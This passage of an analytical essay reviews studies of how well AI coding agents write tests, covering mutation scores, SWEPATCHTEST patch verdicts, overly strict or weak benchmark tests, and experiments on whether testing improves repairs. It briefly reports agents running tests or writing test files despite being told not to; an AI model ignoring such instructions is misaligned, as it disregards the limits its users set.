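| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
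| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The researchers conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. But the first and last columns measure different things, so the gap between them has no exact meaning. A program passes a reference test by behaving correctly in one case, whereas a suite gets credit for a mutant only if the agent thought to test that case. The high validity rates are more informative. The agents usually knew what the program should do, but often did not test the case where the mutant went wrong.

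An experiment with only one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, supports this. When the researchers also gave it the reference program to run, the share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Being able to get the correct output for any input did not help the model choose better inputs.

Weak assertions caused some of the misses. One mutant produces a script for the Zsh shell when the user asks for a script for the Elvish shell. Claude Opus 5 tested that request but checked only that the script was long and mentioned the program's commands, and the Zsh script passed both checks.

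### Suite size and agents' own mutants

The number of tests explains part of the difference between models. Claude Opus 5's suites were on average 8.9% smaller than the reference suites, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were 79.9% smaller. For each model, scores also tended to be higher when the agent had written more tests relative to the reference suite.

Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning setting from low to the highest tested also increased its mutation score from 31.3% to 46.5%. Its cost per application rose from $0.45 to $2.40, compared with $10.56 for Claude Opus 5.

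Combining suites from different models added little. Claude Opus 5's tests alone detected 54% of all the mutants. Adding the tests by GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised this to 59%, leaving 41% that no suite detected.

Some agents wrote programs or mutants of their own to try out their tests, although nobody had told them to. The researchers searched the agents' logs for such attempts:

| Model | Applications with a program of its own | Applications with mutants of its own | Mutation score |
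|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 149 | 33 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 102 | 12 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 0 | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58 | 4 | 28.6% |

Claude Opus 5 made the most mutants and had the highest score, but GPT-5.6 Sol made none and still beat DeepSeek V4 Flash. We can't tell from the table whether making mutants helps, because it covers only four models and they differ in many other ways. Comparing Claude Opus 5's scores on the 33 applications with its scores on the rest would be more informative, but it might be more likely to make mutants when an application is harder. A proper test would use the same model throughout and decide at random whether it works with or without its own mutants.

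Scores would probably be lower with ordinary documentation. The researchers had refined their specifications until unclear wording caused fewer than 5% of the failures in generated tests. For 30 applications whose developers had written extensive documentation, replacing the specification with that documentation cut GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score from 25.5% to 4.0%. With the documentation, the model wrote 40% fewer tests, and a smaller share of them were valid.

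### Why the percentages are not comparable

The three benchmarks differ in much more than the planted fault:

| | SWE Atlas | SWE-Mutation | TestSuiteBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Working code | Buggy code and a description of the problem | A specification |
| What it writes | Tests for the behaviour described | Tests for one bug | Tests for a whole application |
| Tests that fail on correct code | Fail the whole submission | May count as detecting mutants | Do not count |
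| What the main percentage counts | Tasks that pass all three checks | Mutants detected | Mutants detected |

The choice of faults alone can determine whether a test suite passes or scores 0%. A suite with only T1 and T2 passes SWE Atlas's mutation check because both tests fail on a stub that raises an error. The same suite detects two of the three non-equivalent mutants of `discount` from the previous section, for a score of 67%. If an evaluator keeps only the mutants that such suites tend to miss, only the mutant with the wrong boundary at 99 remains, and the suite scores 0%.

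The two benchmarks also score extra tests differently. TestSuiteBench ignores invalid tests and doesn't penalize redundant ones, so an extra test can't lower the score. On SWE Atlas, a submission fails if an extra test passes on the stub. This may be why larger suites were associated with better results on TestSuiteBench and more mutation failures on SWE Atlas.

Even the order of the models can change between benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra on both SWE Atlas and TestSuiteBench. Gemini 3.8 Flash is 3 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on SWE Atlas, within the margin of error, but 12 points behind it on TestSuiteBench. Gemini also ran in different agents, mini-SWE-agent in Scale Labs' SWE Atlas runs and Gemini CLI in TestSuiteBench.

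None of these scores estimates how many wrong repairs an agent's tests would catch in practice. The stubs are much cruder than a typical wrong repair, and the researchers chose the other mutants to be hard to detect or to break a single requirement. Running the tests against incorrect patches that agents have submitted is a harder and more direct check.

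## Whether a fail-to-pass test accepts correct fixes and rejects wrong ones

When a maintainer uses a test to check an agent's patch, the test can accept a wrong patch or reject a correct one, even if it fails on the buggy version and passes on the developers' fix.

Suppose again that the developers' fix for `discount` moved the comparison into a new function, `qualifies(total)`. Two agents submit patches that leave the comparison where it was. One changes `total > 100` to `total >= 99`, which is wrong because an order of 99.5 now gets a discount. The other correctly changes it to `total >= 100`. A new test, T9, asserts that `qualifies(100)` is true.

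| Test | Buggy version | Reference fix | Wrong patch (`>= 99`) | Correct patch (`>= 100`) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2: `discount(100)` is 90 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| T4: `discount(99.5)` is 99.5 | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| T9: `qualifies(100)` is true | fail | pass | fail | fail |

T2 and T9 are fail-to-pass tests, but T2 accepts the wrong patch, and T9 rejects the correct one because the test needs a function that the bug report doesn't require. T4 passes on both original versions, but it is the only one of the three that accepts the correct patch and rejects the wrong one. A suite containing T2 and T4 gives the right result on all four versions.

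### SWEPATCHTEST: running tests on agents' patches

Lu, Wang and colleagues made this comparison on real patches in SWEPATCHTEST, their benchmark from October 2026. It has 619 tasks in ten programming languages, of which 342 come from SWE-Bench Pro, 167 from SWE-bench Multilingual and 110 from DeepSWE, all of them repair benchmarks. For each task, the researchers built one pool of correct patches and one of incorrect patches:

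1. They collected patches from coding agents running 23 different models.
2. They ran the source benchmark's official tests on each patch. Patches that passed went into the correct pool, and the rest went into the incorrect pool.
3. They removed near-duplicates from each pool and kept at most 128 patches, chosen to differ as much as possible in their text.

This left 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches, an average of 45 and 89 per task. An agent writes a test suite for each issue, and the evaluation runs that suite unchanged on the buggy version, the reference fix and every patch in the two pools.

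For task *i*, let *T*ᵢ be the agent's suite, *R*ᵢ the buggy code, *C*ᵢ the correct pool and *W*ᵢ the incorrect pool. As before, *g*ᵢ is 1 if the suite reproduces the bug and 0 otherwise. Two more scores cover the pools:

*w*ᵢ = |{*p* ∈ *W*ᵢ : exec(*T*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ ∘ *p*) = F}| / |*W*ᵢ|

*c*ᵢ = |{*p* ∈ *C*ᵢ : exec(*T*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ ∘ *p*) = P}| / |*C*ᵢ|

So *w*ᵢ is the share of incorrect patches that the suite rejects, and *c*ᵢ is the share of correct patches that it accepts. A run without a usable verdict counts as neither. Averaging *g*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ over the *N* = 619 tasks gives the reproduction, rejection and acceptance rates. The joint validation rate is the share of tasks on which the suite makes no mistake at all:

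JVR = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[*g*ᵢ = 1 and *w*ᵢ = 1 and *c*ᵢ = 1],

where **1**[…] is 1 if the conditions hold and 0 if they do not. A suite that reproduces the bug, accepts every correct patch and rejects nine of ten incorrect ones has *w*ᵢ = 0.9 but adds nothing to the joint rate.

### High rejection rates and a low joint rate

| Model | Bugs reproduced | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | All conditions met |
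|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 49.60% | 84.69% | 61.68% | 5.17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.03% | 82.53% | 49.36% | 4.52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.89% | 80.53% | 44.62% | 3.88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.77% | 85.36% | 53.55% | 3.72% |

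GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest joint rate, but its suites met all the conditions on only 57 of the 619 tasks. Its lead over the two Claude models in the table is not statistically significant.

GPT-5.6 Sol's suites rejected every incorrect patch on 47.66% of tasks and accepted every correct patch on 28.59%. If these two results were independent, both would occur on about 14% of tasks, but only 9.21% met all the conditions. One likely reason is that some suites fail on almost any version of the code, so they reject every incorrect patch but accept no correct ones.

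The results for each task source fit this explanation. On the DeepSWE tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 96.82% of incorrect patches but accepted only 34.26% of correct ones, with a joint rate of 2.73%. On the Multilingual tasks, they rejected a smaller share of incorrect patches (82.57%) but accepted 79.19% of correct ones, with a joint rate of 16.17%. A rejection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the acceptance rate.

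### The Caddy test

One of GPT-5.6 Sol's test suites, for the web server Caddy, shows both kinds of mistake. Caddy's `default_bind` setting specifies the network addresses the server listens on. According to the bug report, the server would not start if the setting contained more than one address. The fix had to allow several addresses and let individual sites override them.

GPT-5.6 Sol's test fails on the buggy version and passes on the reference fix. But unlike the official tests, it doesn't check the order of the addresses, so it accepts a patch that they reject. It also requires an error when `default_bind` is empty, which the official tests don't, so it rejects a patch that passes them. Across the two pools, the test rejected 66.2% of incorrect patches and accepted 49.1% of correct ones.

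The bug report doesn't mention the order of the addresses or an empty setting. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore wrong to require the error, but it had little reason to check the order. The patch that its test "wrongly" accepted may be a reasonable fix that fails the official tests on a detail the report didn't specify.

### What the joint rate depends on

Wu and colleagues note that enlarging a pool can only lower the joint rate or leave it unchanged, if the tasks, labels and results stay the same, since each added patch is another that the suite could misclassify. Suppose a suite classifies each patch correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. With 20 patches per task, it would classify all of them correctly on 82% of tasks. With 133, the average in SWEPATCHTEST, the figure would be 26%. Real errors are not independent, because many patches share the same flaw, but a joint rate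 is still hard to interpret without knowing the size and variety of the pools.

By the same arithmetic, if a random 1% of labels were wrong, a perfect suite would also reach a joint rate of only about 26%.

The labels come from the official tests, so some are probably wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. Tests that are too strict or check too little are among the main causes. Lu and colleagues tried to remove such tasks. A language model rated how well each task's official tests enforced the reported behaviour without requiring a particular implementation, and people reviewed its decisions. This cut the number of tasks from 1,144 to 849, and 270 of the 295 rejected tasks came from SWE-Bench Pro. Lu and colleagues did not measure how many wrong labels remained.

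They then dropped another 230 tasks because a panel of test-writing agents consistently reproduced the bug, which made the benchmark harder than the original set. If GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced the bug in all 230, its reproduction rate over the full 849 tasks would be 70%, compared with 59% on the 619 that were kept. Its joint rate over the 849 is unknown, because an easily reproduced bug may still have many plausible wrong repairs.

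### How much evidence a pass provides

A maintainer with one patch doesn't need a suite that judges 133 patches perfectly. What matters is how much more often the suite passes on correct patches than on wrong ones. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of a pass on the odds that a patch is correct:

odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass given correct) / P(pass given wrong)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If a test is equally likely to pass on correct and wrong patches, the ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the probability that the patch is correct. T1, which checks an order of 50, has a ratio close to 1 because almost any attempt to repair `discount` leaves that price unchanged.

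GPT-5.6 Sol's suites accepted 50.20% of correct patches and 11.43% of incorrect ones, a ratio of about 4.4. If one patch in three is correct, roughly the share in the benchmark, the odds that a patch is correct are 0.5 before the test. A pass multiplies those odds by the ratio, raising them to about 2.2, a probability of 69%. A fail lowers the probability to about 22%, so a maintainer who discarded every rejected patch would lose many correct ones. The ratio is 4.7 for Claude Opus 5 and 2.1 for Kimi K3.

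These figures are only an illustration. Runs without a usable verdict count as failures to reject, so the true share of incorrect patches that pass may be below 11.43% and the ratio above 4.4. The averages also don't show the large differences between tasks. For the Caddy test, the ratio is only about 1.5. If one suite passed on 90% of correct patches and 2% of wrong ones, and another passed on 10% and 21%, their average rates would give a ratio of 4.3, even though a pass from the second suite would be evidence against the patch.

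In a simple model from *CVeDRL* (2026), which trains language models to write tests, passing a test raises confidence in the code only if *p* > 1/(1 + *r*). Here *p* is the probability that the test's assertion is valid, and *r* is the average probability that the test reaches a fault. For example, if a test reaches the fault half the time, its assertions have to be valid more than two thirds of the time.

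Passing several tests multiplies the odds that a patch is correct only to the extent that the tests catch different mistakes. A second test that also uses an order of 100 will usually pass on the same patches as T2, so it adds little. T4 adds more because it can fail on patches that pass T2.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) ran generated tests on patches from a separate repair tool and measured how often the patches that passed were correct. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated tests, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the benchmark's own tests. With GPT-4o, the share was 33.0%. A patch that passed therefore had a 78% chance of being correct with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a 67% chance with GPT-4o. We can't tell how much passing raised those chances without knowing what share of all the patches were correct.

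A pass is weaker evidence when the agent has revised its patch until its own tests passed. In the study by Lin, Zhu and colleagues described earlier, 81% to 100% of the failed repairs by Claude Code and Codex had passed the agents' own checks. Even if every correct repair also passed, the likelihood ratio would be at most 1/0.81, or about 1.2, which would raise a one-in-three chance that the patch is correct to only 38%. The same tests may be much more informative about a patch that somebody else wrote.

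### Wrong patches that pass developers' tests

Developers' tests can also accept wrong fixes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen the tests for the 500 vetted SWE-bench issues. A language model first wrote tests for code affected by the fix, including lines that earlier tests had not reached. It then wrote plausible but wrong versions of the fix that the existing tests accepted, and added tests to reject them.

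The researchers ran the stronger suites on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. The stronger suites rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

In one task, Django had to send a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The developers' fix converts the password with `str()`, but their test used only a password that was already text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and passed the test, although they fail when the password is a number.

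Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have better tests. In 97 of 150 sampled SWE-Bench Pro tasks (65%), Yu and colleagues found at least one patch that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. The share for the vetted SWE-bench issues was 50%.

Yu and colleagues call all the rejected patches semantically incorrect, which is more than their evidence supports. They inspected the new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.78%. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. They also examined 100 rejected patches and found mostly faulty logic and incomplete repairs. But the categories they report are all types of error, so the sample doesn't show how many correct patches the new tests rejected.

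An earlier audit, PatchDiff, shows how hard that judgement can be. Wu and colleagues report that it examined 877 patches that had passed the SWE-bench tests. Running all of the projects' developer tests, not just those the benchmark selects, exposed 68 wrong patches. Automatically generated tests found 260 patches that behaved differently from the reference fix. The researchers inspected 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

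Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, looked for gaps in the tests without relying on agents' patches. They altered the reference fix for each of the 500 issues and ran the developers' tests on the altered versions. For 385 issues, at least one altered version passed, even after filters had removed versions that appeared equivalent to the fix. In a sample of 77 of these issues, the most common reason was that the tests covered too few inputs (56%). Weak assertions accounted for 17%.

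In one Django task, the test accepted an incomplete fix. The developers changed the format of the text that `escape()` produces and updated `urlize()`, which reads that text. Their test checked only `escape()`, so an agent's patch passed even though it did not update `urlize()` to read the new format.

The tests that Li and colleagues added lowered the top ten agents' scores by 4.2% to 9.0%. Yu and colleagues' test suites lowered the top 30 agents' scores by an average of 14.56 percentage points. The two teams used different models, agents and filters, so the share of passing patches that are wrong is still uncertain.

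### Tests that are too strict

T9 resembles a real case from pylint, a Python code checker. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report never mentions that name, so a correct fix without the function fails before any assertion runs.

OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 of the 500 vetted issues, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests enforced details of one implementation. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description left out. This selection favours problem cases, so the percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark. But 35.5% of 138 is 49 tasks, so at least 9.8% of the 500 have tests that are too strict.

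A test can reject a fix over a small detail. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a task in which a program's help text omitted an option. The original `usage()` function prints the help text, but the official test requires it to return the text as a string. A model checking the task made the change requested in the bug report by adding the missing option to the printed text, but its patch got no credit.

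Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, measured how common it is for tests to reject reasonable correct fixes. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the task description and the tests, but not the reference fix, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as too strict only if both models answered no. Among tasks that earlier audits had classified, this method flagged 100 of the 112 classified as too strict and 4 of the 94 classified as fine.

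It flagged 117 of the 500 vetted SWE-bench issues (23%) and 258 of the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks (35%). The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged SWE-bench issues and 88% of the others. In one flagged task, a Django date widget crashed when someone entered a very large year. According to the bug report, a fix only had to stop the crash, but the test required the exact text "0-0-0" in response.

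The gap in scores could just mean that the flagged tasks were harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen only the test requirements that the description had left open. Each loosened suite still had to fail on the buggy version and pass on the reference fix. The researchers then retested 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, and 1,331 of them (61%) passed.

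Loosening any test would let some wrong patches pass, so the researchers repeated the procedure on tasks that neither model had flagged. When the instructions forced Claude to loosen something, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. When Claude could decline, it left all of those tests unchanged. The comparison supports the flags, although Claude edited the tests and was also one of the judges. A patch that passes a loosened test may also be wrong in the part that the test no longer checks.

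If all the newly accepted patches were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 solved issues, or about 7 to 12 percentage points. This upper limit is similar in size to the drop Yu and colleagues found with stronger tests. The developers' tests for one benchmark can therefore both accept many wrong patches and reject many correct ones.

### Making tests stronger but not stricter

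The same bug can have very different correct fixes. For a bug in the database Redis, where a script stored a number in the wrong format, Lu and colleagues found one correct patch that changed the scripting code and another that changed a number-formatting library. A test that runs the script and checks the stored value would accept both patches, but a test that requires a call to a particular helper function could reject one of them.

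Li and colleagues filter out some tests of the second kind automatically. They rewrite the reference fix without changing what it does, for example by renaming functions or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and discard any new test that fails on a rewritten version. T9, for example, would fail once `qualifies` was renamed. But the rewritten versions all produce the same output as the reference fix, so this check cannot catch a test that rejects other correct outputs, like the one that requires "0-0-0". For such cases, they use a language model to judge whether the new test is tied to the reference fix.

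## Whether more or better tests lead to better repairs

A test that exposes a wrong patch improves the repair only if the agent then corrects the patch. Suppose an agent changes `total > 100` to `total >= 99` and then writes T4, which expects no discount on an order of 99.5. T4 fails, the agent changes 99 to 100, and the repair is now correct. If the first patch had been right, T4 would have passed and the repair would have stayed the same. If a benchmark's official tests check only an order of exactly 100, both patches pass, so the agent's score stays the same even though its repair improved.

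Several experiments have changed how agents test and then counted the repairs. In most of them, the testing changed much more than the number of repairs did.

### Repairing bugs without running tests

Lin and colleagues compared two groups of agents on 200 SWE-bench tasks. One group could run code freely. The other was told not to run tests and was not given the software that the projects needed to run.

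| Agent and model | Repairs without running tests | Repairs with free use of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 127 | 131 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 147 | 148 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 20 | 20 |

When Claude Code and Codex could test freely, they gained 21 repairs and lost 16 compared with when they were told not to run tests, a net gain of 5 in 400 attempts. Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite the instruction, but it got a usable result only about 0.4 times per task, compared with about 5 when it could test freely. When Lin and colleagues blocked its test commands on 100 of the tasks, it repaired 63 bugs, compared with 67 when it could test freely. Working without tests cut its token use by more than half.

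The models may have needed fewer tests because they had seen some of the fixes in training. Lin and colleagues consider this unlikely for OpenCode, because its model's training data ended before the vetted SWE-bench issues were released. But those issues come from the original 2023 SWE-bench, and their fixes were public by 2023.

OpenCode made the most repairs, 31, when it was allowed at most one test run. With unlimited runs, test output filled its limited context, and it submitted no patch on nearly half of the tasks.

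### Asking for more or fewer test files

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied 5,000 runs on the 500 vetted SWE-bench issues. In 3,000 of them, six models worked in mini-SWE-agent with its standard prompt, which recommends testing edge cases but leaves the choice of tests to the model. The last column compares statements that print a value for the model to read with assertions:

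| Model | Runs with a new test file | Issues repaired | Prints per assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | too few files |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 6.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 5.0 |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it repaired nearly as many issues as the model that repaired the most. It may still have checked its work in other ways, because Chen and colleagues counted only Python files with typical test names. Their count left out one-line checks and runs of the project's existing tests.

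The files also contained about five prints for every assertion. A printed value can help an agent understand a bug, but the agent has to notice for itself that the value is wrong.

Comparing models can't separate the effect of testing from other differences in ability. Chen and colleagues therefore ran four of the models again with a changed prompt. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and asked Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to write none.

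| Model | Request | Issues where the model started or stopped writing test files | Repairs before | Repairs after | Change in points (95% interval) | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | 0.0 (−2.8 to 2.8) | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −1.0 (−3.4 to 1.4) | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −2.6 (−6.4 to 1.2) | −49.0% |
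| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −1.8 (−5.8 to 2.2) | −32.9% |

None of the differences in repairs is statistically significant. Gemini's 36.8% is low mainly because it already wrote test files for most of the other issues. Kimi K2 Thinking still wrote test files for 151 issues after being asked to write none.

GPT-5.2 repaired the same total number of issues with both prompts, but 27 issues were repaired only with the new prompt and 27 only with the old one. Each model had one run per prompt, so it is unknown how many of these results would have changed if the same prompt had been run twice. The runs with the old prompt also came from a public leaderboard, and some used a different release of mini-SWE-agent or a different connection to the model.

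The experiment changed the number of test files but never measured whether they could detect the bug, so it doesn't show that discriminating tests are useless. A file containing only T1, which checks an order of 50 and passes on the buggy code, counts the same as a file containing T2, which checks an order of 100 and detects the bug. Xu and Wu's replays suggest that many of an agent's passing checks are like T1.

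The intervals also don't rule out a useful effect. GPT-5.2 failed to repair 141 issues with the standard prompt. If its new tests had exposed the mistake in 15% of them, and it had then corrected half of those patches, it would have repaired about 11 more issues. That gain of 2.1 percentage points would probably have been too small to detect in this experiment. Both models that wrote fewer tests repaired slightly fewer issues, so the results are compatible with a small benefit from testing or none.

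### Telling agents whether their checks detect the bug

In their feedback trial, Xu and Wu tried to improve the quality of the checks. Of the six attempts at each task, two were baseline runs. In two others, the agent received a general reminder about testing after its checks passed, and in the remaining two it received the result of replaying those checks on the buggy version. Comparing the reminder and replay runs separates the effect of the replay result from the effect of receiving any message about testing.

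| Share of runs | Baseline | Reminder | Replay result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended with only passing checks that also pass on the buggy version | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Had a passing check that fails on the buggy version | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Patch passed the official tests | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Xu and Wu estimated the effects by comparing runs on the same task, so their estimates differ slightly from what subtracting the table's figures gives. Compared with the reminder, the replay result lowered the share of runs with only uninformative passes by 7.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 12.9) and raised the share with a discriminating check by 7.4 points (1.7 to 13.0). Repair success was 0.5 points higher (−3.7 to 4.7), so the trial found no clear change in repair success.

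Before the trial, Xu and Wu set 10 points as the smallest effect of interest, because a change of that size would affect which patches a maintainer accepts. Both improvements in the checks are below 10 points, but their intervals include it. The replay result helped this agent test better, but the benefit may or may not be large enough to matter in practice.

Xu and Wu attribute about a third of the total improvement over the baseline to the reminder. That share is uncertain because the interval for the reminder's own effect, a 3.2-point reduction, runs from a 7.6-point reduction to a 1.1-point increase.

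The replays were quick, but the agents did more work after receiving the messages. Runs averaged 440 seconds with the replay result and 381 seconds with the reminder.

The two smaller experiments on 20 of the tasks gave much less precise results:

| Setup | Change in runs with only uninformative passes, replay result compared with reminder (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol, required to plan, carry out the plan and verify | −3.1 points (−10.5 to 4.3) |
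| gpt-5.6-terra, free to work in any order | +2.5 points (−16.1 to 21.1) |

With gpt-5.6-terra, the reminder alone lowered the share of such runs by 7.5 points. Xu and Wu conclude that the cheaper reminder helps more broadly. With 20 tasks and such wide intervals, the experiments can't establish that, and they can't rule out a large benefit from replays either.

The trial had little chance of detecting a change in repairs. The replay result moved about 8 in every 100 runs out of the group with only uninformative passes. If about a third of the patches in those 8 runs were wrong, as in the trial overall, correcting all of them would have raised repair success by less than 3 percentage points.

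The trial also measured an improvement in *passing* checks, but only a check that fails on the patch can lead to a correction. If an agent adds T2 and it passes, the agent has better evidence for its patch but no reason to change it. That evidence could still help a maintainer decide whether to merge the patch.

### Training a model to write tests

The largest gains in repairs come from a training experiment. Lu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open-weight model, to imitate examples of test writing. They chose the examples using their SWEPATCHTEST scores. The examples were full transcripts of another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, working on projects that were not in the evaluation.

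One version of Qwen trained only on 1.9 billion tokens of repair transcripts. Three others trained on the same transcripts and on additional transcripts of test writing:

- 2 billion tokens, chosen because the resulting tests reproduced the bug
- 2 billion tokens from the same pool, chosen because the tests accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones
- 4 billion tokens, made up of the previous 2 billion and another 2 billion chosen in the same way from a larger pool

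The first table gives the results for test writing on SWEPATCHTEST:

| Training data | Bugs reproduced | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | All conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs only | 8.9% | 20.8% | 25.3% | 1.3% |
| + 2 billion, chosen by reproduction | 39.3% | 59.0% | 44.0% | 2.3% |
| + 2 billion, chosen by patch verdicts | 40.4% | 64.4% | 50.3% | 3.2% |
| + 4 billion, chosen by patch verdicts | 41.2% | 72.1% | 51.6% | 3.9% |

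The second gives the share of bugs that the same four versions repaired, averaged over four attempts:

| Training data | Vetted SWE-bench issues | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs only | 67.5% | 55.1% | 46.6% |
| + 2 billion, chosen by reproduction | 69.5% | 62.1% | 49.0% |
| + 2 billion, chosen by patch verdicts | 70.2% | 63.0% | 49.2% |
| + 4 billion, chosen by patch verdicts | 71.8% | 63.3% | 50.7% |

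With the most test-writing data, the model repaired 4 to 8 percentage points more bugs than with repair transcripts alone. It also needed about a quarter fewer steps on average.

These gains may have causes other than better testing. The test-writing transcripts also show an agent exploring projects, editing files and running commands, all of which are useful for repairs. Adding them also doubled or tripled the amount of training data. The experiment did not test whether another 2 billion tokens of repair transcripts would have produced the same improvement.

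The two versions with 2 billion extra tokens are a better comparison for test quality, because they differ only in how Lu and colleagues chose the transcripts. Choosing by patch verdicts raised the repair rate by 0.8 points on the 500 vetted issues (about four repairs), 1.0 on Multilingual and 0.2 on Pro. All three differences favour the better tests, but Lu and colleagues did not check whether they were statistically significant. They ran significance tests only on the strictest SWEPATCHTEST score, and those did not compare the two selection methods directly.

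### Running every test on every patch

An agent with only its own test and patch can't tell which of them is wrong when the test fails. In *TEX*, by Gokul, Bansal and colleagues (2026), four agents work on the same bug, and each writes a test and a patch. The system runs every test on every patch, which gives 16 results. Each agent sees the results of its test on all four patches and of its patch on all four tests, then revises both. The cycle runs for three rounds.

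The agents used Claude Sonnet 4 on 433 of the vetted SWE-bench issues. These are the average results for one agent's test or patch:

| Stage | Tests that reproduce the bug | Patches that pass the official tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before any shared results | 77.4% | 57.8% |
| After round 1 | 84.1% | 58.9% |
| After round 2 | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| After round 3 | 84.4% | 59.8% |

The tests improved by 7 points and the patches by 2 points, or about nine issues. Both gains come from a single run. Gokul and colleagues put the cost at 12 times that of one agent. An experiment on 42 issues compared agents that shared test results with agents that saw only the results of their own tests on their own patches. The tests scored 66.7% with sharing and 63.1% without it, but with so few issues, the gap is only weak evidence that sharing improves tests.

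The share of issues with at least one correct patch among the four fell from 68.4% to 67.9%. The shared results therefore seem to have helped agents reach a repair that another agent had already found, but not to repair bugs that none of the four had fixed.

After the last round, the system discards tests that pass on the buggy version and picks the one that passes on the most patches. This vote raised the reproduction rate from 84.4% to 86.4%, but it favours lenient tests. Suppose three agents submit the correct patch for `discount` and the fourth submits `total >= 99`. A suite with only T2 passes on all four patches, while a suite with T2 and T4 passes on three because T4 fails on the incorrect patch. The vote therefore picks the weaker suite. SWT-Bench doesn't penalize that choice, since both suites fail on the buggy version and pass on the reference fix.

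Gokul and colleagues used the vote to choose a test, not a patch. Choosing well among patches could have helped more than the extra rounds did. Before the agents shared any results, picking the best of the four patches for each issue would have repaired 68.4% of the issues, compared with 57.8% for a random pick. Generated tests could recover part of that difference, but in the SWT-Bench experiment described earlier, filtering by generated tests discarded most of the correct repairs.

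### Telling agents which testing technique to use

Dan Luu's *agentic testing* (2026) compared 26 prompts and four "skills" (instruction files that an agent can load). The task was to write a new Rust program for the Zstd compression format, not to repair a bug. GPT-5.6 Sol made 160 attempts per condition, half at medium effort and half at a higher setting. Each condition's score was the share of attempts that passed every hidden test.

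No prompt did much better than the others, and the prompt without any testing instructions did better than average. A prompt that said only "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher still. Luu attributes that difference to chance and warns against trusting the exact ranking.

Agents often named a technique without using it. When prompted to use mutation testing, they mostly wrote ordinary tests and tried a few changes to the code. Very few carried out the full procedure, so the result is weak evidence about whether mutation testing would help an agent that did it properly.

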